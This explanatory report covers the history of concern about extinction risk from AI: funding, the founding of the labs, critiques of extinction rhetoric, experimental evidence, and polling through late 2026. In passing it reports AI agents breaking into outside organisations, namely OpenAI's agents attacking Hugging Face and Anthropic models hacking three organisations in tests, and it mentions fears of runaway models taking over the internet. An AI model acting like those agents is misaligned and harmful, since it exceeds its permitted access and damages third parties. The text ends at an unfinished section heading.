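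Many researchers now worry more about AI speeding up its own development than about the older idea of a program rewriting its own code. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees largely agreed that AI agents would progress from assistants to developers able to work on their own, but disagreed about what would happen next. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use, so outsiders might not see the change coming.

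Evidence on this question has begun to partly persuade some former sceptics. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. The estimate is based on test scores, and Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report as commercially sensitive. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones, and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

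Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. People who already feared an intelligence explosion have nevertheless become more alarmed. Kokotajlo now expects one in 2027, although Mother Jones reports that most people who share his fears still think the extreme risks are a few years away. LeCun and Marcus doubt that current methods lead to human-level AI at any speed, so a doubled pace of development would not by itself answer their objections.

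## How much did funding, organisations and company interests matter?

Hinton and Bengio say they changed their minds because of what AI could do. But a small number of donors paid for most of the institutes, surveys and conferences that kept the old arguments in circulation. Some people who were worried about AI risk also founded or joined the companies that now build the most powerful systems, and critics argue that talk of extinction serves those companies.

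### Who paid

In 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, about five times the combined yearly budgets of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat that year as a turning point because the new donors had fewer ties to MIRI. The most important of these donors was Open Philanthropy. It started a programme on AI risk in 2016 under Karnofsky, who had thoroughly criticised MIRI four years earlier, and by 2023 it had given the field about $330 million.

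Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its spending has grown much faster. Its AI safety grants totalled roughly $46 million in 2023. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is nearly half of the total it had given the field by 2023.

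Forecasters underestimated how much Open Philanthropy would spend on AI grants. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, found that the yearly total had risen by about $9 million a year since 2015, and extended the trend to $105 million in 2025. The Metaculus forecast was $70 million. The actual total was more than three times the higher forecast, though the categories may not match exactly.

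The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists sums for the other donors, though many of these sums are best guesses. It counts a different set of Coefficient Giving's grants, which probably explains its higher figure for 2025.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $400m | $1bn |
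| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund financed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m | $30m |

Coefficient Giving provided roughly three-quarters of the money in the bulletin's list for 2025. It also funds organisations whose findings people cite as evidence about AI. It recently gave Epoch AI $68 million over three years, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Both publish work that others can check, but they are less independent of each other than two universities with different funders would be. Their shared funder also says that people who took short timelines seriously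 look "increasingly correct".

The largest increases in funding came after Hinton, Bengio and the company heads had spoken out in 2023, so they can't have caused those warnings. Earlier grants may have contributed. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023, the month before the center published its statement on extinction. The grant helped to pay for an organisation that could collect signatures, but it doesn't explain why Hinton signed.

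In surveys of AI researchers taken while the grants were growing and before ChatGPT, support for more safety research rose sharply, but the median estimate of the probability of an extinction-level outcome did not change. One would expect this if the money made AI safety a normal subject to work on without making the typical researcher more afraid.

### Forums, fellowships and government posts

The donors had to build a profession almost from nothing. No university offered a degree in AI safety, so they could not judge applicants by the usual credentials. They paid for online courses, conferences, student groups, fellowships, and forums where people shared research without formal peer review. The best-known fellowship, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts MATS's admission rate at 4 to 7 per cent and reports that over 80 per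 cent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an invented computer science student whose path into the AI safety community, they say, is a real one. The student, who is worried about the ethics of the technology, joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student then takes a job building language models, reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings, and eventually notices that this community is influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments. Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's forums and careers advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another, so that the community produces both the claims about AI and the people who assess them.

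They also stress how much one donor could do. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, made a burst of grants through the Future Fund, the charitable arm of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but most of the organisations it had supported carried on.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same study to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a small group has a large influence on policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that research outside universities avoids some of academia's faults but also loses some of its strengths. A *Washington Post* article about elite universities, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, reported that some outside critics thought the community's claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

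Sharing funders, conferences and assumptions doesn't make the community's claims false; cancer researchers also have these in common with one another. But agreement among five people who took the same courses, read the same book and depend on the same donor is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who reached the conclusion separately. The 2022 forecasting tournament had this problem, since many of its experts had been to effective altruism meetups.

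Members of the community have also moved into government and policy organisations, though fewer figures exist for this than for the grants. In 2024 the United States made Paul Christiano head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Officials had a practical reason for such choices, since they suddenly needed expertise on the dangers of advanced AI and few others had spent years studying them.

### The worried founders

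The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. It turned to the dangers around 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might do great harm. It then helped to launch DeepMind, the first company with the stated mission of building AGI. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor, who became the company's first investor.

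OpenAI followed in 2015, with Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledging $1 billion. Its founders wanted AGI to benefit all of humanity and at first planned to publish their technology freely. They later dropped that plan, partly because they feared what malicious people might do with the technology. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that AI doom literature inspired Altman to found the company.

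Dario Amodei and Christiano both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each led its safety team at some point. Campos and Schiff write that Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky were more hopeful than Yudkowsky's institute. They expected AI to improve gradually and thought the safety problems were solvable. If that was right, the best way to make progress was to run experiments on the most capable models, which companies had. Amodei left OpenAI after 2020 to start Anthropic, and Christiano left to start a research non-profit that later produced an organisation for testing the companies' systems.

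The founders' stated motives are consistent with what several of them had said and done earlier. Amodei had been publishing on AI accidents for years before Anthropic had a product. That doesn't show what motivates the companies now that they have investors and rivals.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

The blogger henryaj, an effective altruist since about 2013, makes the charge in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. He points to two contributions. Christiano and Amodei helped invent a method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned an erratic text generator into a useful product. Effective altruists were also among the first to work out scaling laws, which show how predictably a model improves as developers spend more on training. Those laws made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars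 on one model.

He also cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI before GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. henryaj compares this unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard's decision to keep his idea for a nuclear chain reaction quiet until he feared that Germany was building a bomb.

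He admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The same problem arises in effective altruists' arguments over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so brought the danger closer. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say in how the company approached safety.

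The defence is stronger for money than for people. Another donor's $30 million would have bought the same computers, but if most of Amodei's colleagues doubted his plan, it is less obvious that somebody else would have pushed it through at that time. But Google's researchers had published the transformer in 2017 without being motivated by such fears, and several companies could have afforded to make it bigger. Worried people therefore probably brought powerful language models forward, perhaps by a few years, but somebody would very likely have built them anyway. Some in the field have acted on this concern. Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the community, closed one of its main programmes partly because the programme might have been helping to accelerate AI.

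### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of existential risk serves AI companies' interests. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making. He compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who decided in December 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He says AI executives have taken a new approach by drawing attention to a hypothetical catastrophe. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can handle them.

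His main evidence is from 2023. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them followed one. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. He doubts that the executives planned this together, and thinks they just noticed that the story worked.

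Timnit Gebru, who studied the harms of AI at Google, also sees the warnings as a diversion, because they come from people who invest heavily in the same technology. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises a separate objection from Gebru and Émile Torres, that effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) and rationalism have made the field ideologically uniform and shut out other voices. In an introduction quoted by Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf extend the complaint to computer science, where they think the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what researchers can publish. Gebru, for example, lost her job at Google after it asked her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. Some of her colleagues resented the attention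 Hinton received for leaving in 2023, because he had not protested when she lost her job.

These accounts lead to different predictions. If talk of extinction is a tactic, the people who use it should gain from it, companies that face the same laws should say similar things, and those laws should get weaker. If the concern comes from a shared ideology, it should be sincere but concentrated among people reached by the same donors and forums. If it follows the evidence, it should also appear among people with nothing to gain, and grow when AI improves.

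The concern is much older than the companies. Good wrote about it 45 years before DeepMind was founded, and the Singularity Institute turned to the dangers ten years before OpenAI was founded. So the companies did not invent the concern, but Kayser-Bril could reply that they only needed to adopt it.

Some of the people who warned about AI risk acted against their own financial interests. Hinton gave up his post at Google. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. The incentives have since become more mixed, because Coefficient Giving now encourages company employees to leave and start safety organisations with its money. But AI companies still offer extremely high wages, so few people would choose safety research for the pay.

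AI companies have taken different public positions on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday at the British government's AI safety summit in 2023. Both companies had as much reason as OpenAI to avoid strict rules. If warning of extinction is a clever way to escape regulation, it is odd that Meta chose the opposite message. A company can also protect its interests by calling such warnings a distraction.

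The effect on the law is also mixed. The AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 placed duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal had not done. So the companies that were supposed to benefit from the talk of catastrophe in 2023 faced stricter rules after it. The Commission did not propose loosening and delaying parts of the Act until late 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech.

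Kayser-Bril is more convincing about the gap between what companies say about the danger and what rules they accept. Altman signed the statement on extinction in 2023. A year later OpenAI opposed a California bill on the safety of the largest models, saying it preferred federal rules. Meta, which had not warned of extinction, also opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. Companies seem to judge each law by what it would cost them, whatever they have said about the danger. An opinion piece in The Wire Science makes the related point that warning of a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than dealing with the harm its products already do.

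Even the tobacco comparison can be read in two ways. Kayser-Bril notes that not even the nuclear industry advertised its capacity for catastrophe. That could mean that AI executives found a marketing tactic that other industries had missed, or that telling the public your product might kill everyone is usually bad for business and some executives said it because they believed it.

Critics also say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues found no sign of this, although funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022 to $25.2 billion. A simpler explanation for the rise is that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed the public at the same time. One of the seven philosophers and researchers who wrote the paper works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a moratorium, but that doesn't make the ChatGPT explanation less plausible.

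The tactical version therefore doesn't explain where the concern came from, though some executives have probably found the concern useful. The ideological version does better, because shared donors and reading explain why the early field looked as it did and why its members were ready when politicians turned to them. But they don't explain Hinton and Bengio, who had known the arguments for years and changed their minds only when the systems improved. Members of the community also disagree bitterly about whether OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced the danger or caused most of it.

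An executive's warning or reassurance is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, because an executive may have several reasons to give it.

### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction directly. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

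Participants saw either five headlines with a short opening text or no headlines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

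People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, whereas they should have fallen if fear of extinction pushed out other worries. The second increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants in every group remained more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction when they rated AI's capability and the likelihood of each outcome.

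In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale. After correction, that result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger, found a small increase that was indistinguishable from zero. A real effect the size of the earlier one should have appeared again, so the earlier result was more likely due to chance, although the third experiment had no British participants.

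This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or deepfakes. But it covers a single exposure to five headlines, not years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly at once, whereas a parliament that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites other researchers who think influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

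The quarrel between the two camps may have made that kind of distraction worse. Gebru set out in 2022 to start a "Slow AI" movement, and a year later she and other ethics researchers harshly criticised the call for a pause because it focused on extinction. Yet both sides wanted companies to slow down, and both had reason to support independent audits. To find out whether the warnings left victims of present harms worse off, someone would have to compare budgets, hearings and laws from before and after 2023.

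## Why did public and political concern rise, fall and rise again?

Before 2023, hardly any government treated catastrophic risk from AI as its responsibility. Political interest then rose quickly, fell in 2024 and 2025, and returned much stronger in 2026. Public fear changed more slowly, and polls show that many Americans were worried throughout.

### The rise of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but none of the leading companies paused. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) calls the signatories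 experts, though anyone could sign the letter.

Governments took more notice, especially after Hinton left Google and the heads of the main AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models.

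The British public had begun to worry too. In 2016 the polling company YouGov began asking Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and only 5 per cent chose robots or AI that year. *There has been a 10pt increase* (YouGov, 2023) reported that the share jumped in 2023.

### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

California nearly adopted a strict law, SB 1047, which OpenAI and Meta opposed. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger because a small model used for sensitive work may do more harm than a large one used for trivial work. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers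 to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. The next international summit was held in Paris three weeks later, and its organisers had replaced "safety" in the title with "action". Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

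People who worked on AI safety felt the change. *Have we already lost?* (2026), by a researcher who had helped devise the companies' voluntary safety policies, answered no to its title question but concluded that those policies were unlikely to hold. Most companies had adopted looser policies than the first one, which was Anthropic's, and Anthropic had since loosened its own. The researcher also thought the new American administration had made international agreement much less likely.

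Public conversation also moved on. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalled that people had started using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties, and had "stopped talking about the end of the world".

Companies kept releasing models during this lull without a catastrophe, which was a very weak test of the main warnings about AI. Critics nevertheless often accused the people who had given those warnings of crying wolf. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement did not predict a disaster by any date, and Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years for smarter-than-human AI runs until 2043. If there were a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade, spread evenly, the chance would be about 1 per cent a year, and the first two years would pass without a catastrophe about 98 per cent of the time.

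Critics had a better case against how some campaigners chose a limit for AI capability. The pause letter set it at GPT-4, and companies have since released far more powerful models without a catastrophe. The letter was a request for time to prepare, not a prediction that the next model would be deadly, but many readers naturally took it as a prediction. Other critics compared the warnings with the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong that day, partly because programmers had spent years repairing the software.

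### The return in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The people who had asked the companies to stop in 2023 were outsiders.

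Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his announcement on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reports that he was still somewhat hopeful, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

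Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's main safety teams, then publicly backed Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Two more Anthropic safety researchers supported Coxon's account.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. According to Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), he feared that a swarm of runaway models might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. *Politico* also pointed out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all agreed to slow down, American courts might treat the agreement as illegal collusion.

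Politicians from both parties reacted within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described a forum in Washington where Sanders appeared with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September.

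Trump did not accept the case for legal limits. He has called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that cannot be enforced in court. Under it, the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a responsible board committee at each company.

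### A hundred times the audience

More senior people had said the same thing before Coxon. Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence until he resigned in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma worked on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026. The table lists the three resignation posts, along with two things that changed between them. The view counts are from Lichtenberg.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
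|---|---|---|---|
| Views on X | 6.1 million | about 1 million in 48 hours | over 100 million within days |
| Had a company's AI agents publicly been caught attacking outsiders? | No | No | Yes |
| Did most Americans oppose new data centres? | No | Opinion was turning | Yes |

Views count how often a post appeared on a screen, so 100 million views does not mean that 100 million people saw the post, let alone agreed with it. The figure for Sharma also covers only two days. But these problems are too small to explain a gap of about a hundredfold.

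Coxon's post was blunter than Leike's, though Lichtenberg calls the two "nearly identical". Leike complained that at OpenAI safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril". Coxon said that AI could kill everyone, gave a date, and claimed that his colleagues believed it too. A senior colleague then confirmed it. The blunt wording and quick endorsement probably explain some of the extra attention Coxon's post received, although company heads had signed the same claim in 2023.

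Coxon also had less to reveal than Leike. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He left after only four months, before any of his shares vested, so it was hard to accuse him of talking up their value.

### What the polls measured

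Comparable polls on this subject are rare, as Our World in Data has pointed out, and most ask a question only once. The best repeated question is YouGov's, which asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked it in April 2023, soon after the pause letter, and again that November, after the Bletchley summit. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result of a later survey with the same wording.

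| Date | US adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The seven months of warnings between the first two surveys did not make Americans more afraid by this measure. The three-point fall could almost be chance, since the margin of error on the November survey is at least two points. The drop to 36 per cent is too big to be chance, and it came a few weeks after Trump's election.

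By the autumn of 2026, concern had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

Fear seems to have started growing well before the events of 2026. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44 per cent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, against 70 per cent for nuclear weapons. When YouGov asked 1,770 American adults a similar question for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The questions were not identical, so the nine-point rise is approximate. If the rise is real, it happened while governments were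 losing interest.

Using AI does not seem to make people less concerned either. In the earlier of those polls, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never did. In the October 2025 poll, 85 per cent of people who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Evidently, many Americans find AI helpful and are still concerned about it.

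Newspapers reported very different levels of fear after Coxon's resignation. The Politico figures come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and the figures from ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos come from The Pulse of NH. The third set comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll of US adults | What it asked | Headline figure | Share with the strongest fear |
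|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September (2,064 people) | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% said moderate or higher | 37% said significant or almost certain |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% said high | 33% said high |

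The headline figures run from 33 to 73 per cent, mainly because each pollster set a different threshold for concern. The last column is much more consistent, and shows that more than a third of Americans were seriously afraid in the autumn of 2026. In April 2023, only 19 per cent told YouGov they were very concerned about AI ending the human race. Some of the difference comes from the wording, because ending the human race is more extreme than threatening its survival. A large increase in strong fear still looks likely.

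### Jobs are a separate fear

Many polls that appear to measure fear of catastrophe partly measure worry about jobs. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Majorities in both parties were worried about jobs. The parties differed more on extinction, which 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans rated a high risk.

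Fear about job losses has also grown gradually. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026, and from 63 to 73 per cent among people under 30, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Much of this worry is about other people's jobs. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported, 72 per cent were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI.

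King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects by May 2026, and one in five expected AI to cause civil unrest. The Hugging Face incident happened two months later, so it can't have caused these concerns.

### Incidents, electricity bills or a cascade

The simplest explanation for the rise in concern in 2026 is that AI systems did something alarming. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, and days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Pollsters at The Argument have observed that public opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. The ABC poll fits this, because the risk that the most people rated high, at 73 per cent, was AI hacking into secure computers, which had just happened.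 Yet 52 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents doing so, while 33 per cent were more concerned about the agents.

The second possibility is that Americans were already angry about AI for other reasons and were ready to believe the worst. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and Lichtenberg reports that three separate trackers found that a majority turned against them in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, both moved to pause or restrict construction. By September, 77 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about higher electricity rates.

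This helps explain why politicians responded so fast, since criticising AI companies had become popular, but it explains the fear of extinction less well. An Associated Press poll found that about 60 per cent of voters, regardless of party, want limits on new data centres. If anger about data centres were turning into fear of extinction, conservatives should have become more afraid too, but YouGov's figures show they have not. Dislike of Trump, who has promoted AI enthusiastically, may have done more to move liberals, though none of these polls tests that.

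People in countries with different politics are also worried. When Politico's pollsters asked the same questions in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, between 55 and 65 per cent of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). In an online survey of 1,800 Russians in early November, 59 per cent thought fears of losing control of AI were definitely or probably justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that this view was most common among people over 60. In the United States, by contrast, young people are the most likely to call AI bad for society.

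Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a belief that seems more likely the more people repeat it, because hearing it often makes it come to mind more easily. People may repeat it because they take other people's agreement as evidence, or because they want to fit in.

A simple model shows how agreement can grow without new evidence. Suppose that people judge in turn whether a warning is true, that each has a private clue that is right 60 per cent of the time, and that everyone hears the earlier verdicts. If the first two people say the warning is true, a third whose clue suggests it is false should still agree with them, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that should agree for the same reason. Even if a million people agree, their verdict rests on the first two people's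 clues, which, when they match, are right 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent, of the time.

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Judging whether Coxon was right therefore requires looking at the evidence the first speakers had, rather than at his 100 million views or at whether September's reaction was a cascade.

The July letter is the best evidence for telling the three explanations apart. Its signatories knew about the attack on Hugging Face, most Americans already opposed data centres, and more than a thousand insiders had signed, many of them senior to Coxon. By Lichtenberg's account, it still drew a far smaller political response than the one in September. Incidents and anger were both present in July, so they can't by themselves explain what happened seven weeks later. New information may explain part of the difference, since the investigators published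 their report on the attack in late August and OpenAI had meanwhile warned that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. The rest probably comes from how quickly a short, frightening post can spread, which is what we would expect from a cascade.

A cascade fits the behaviour of insiders and politicians especially well. Hubinger and his colleagues had held their views for some time, but stated them this plainly only after Coxon had. Researchers had kept quiet about the danger for years because they were afraid of looking unserious, and each person who speaks makes the next less likely to look that way. In their case the cascade revealed existing opinions. It seems less likely to have changed what most people thought of AI. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, barely different from its result in March, before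 the July attack and Coxon's resignation. The proper test would be to ask the public the same question about extinction just before and just after Coxon's post, but no pollster seems to have done so.

### What the concern has changed

Americans mostly want AI companies to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 per cent favoured continuing. In Quinnipiac's, which offered more choices, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop until the systems' safety could be evaluated. Some 86 per cent supported mandatory independent safety standards even if these delayed development. Trump voters were almost evenly divided over a pause, with 44 per cent for and 40 per cent against, and nearly half thought the United States should take risks to stay ahead of other countries.

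The administration has responded with new bodies instead of binding rules. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that will consult AI companies, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Justice Department has set up a task force on crimes involving advanced AI. On 6 November, three days after the midterm elections, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*.

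Democrats won both chambers of Congress in those elections and take control in January 2027. They plan bills on electricity costs, independent safety assessments and companies' liability for harm. According to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, voters passed about 33 of some 45 local measures to restrict data centres, and their main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. The result was therefore not a vote about extinction.

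The most drastic proposal, from Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, is still in committee. It would halt work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP until a federal review process exists, ban superintelligence, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Its threshold is a tenth of the one in the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and by most estimates GPT-4 exceeded it in 2023. If Congress passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

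## Did concern about biological catastrophe follow the same course?

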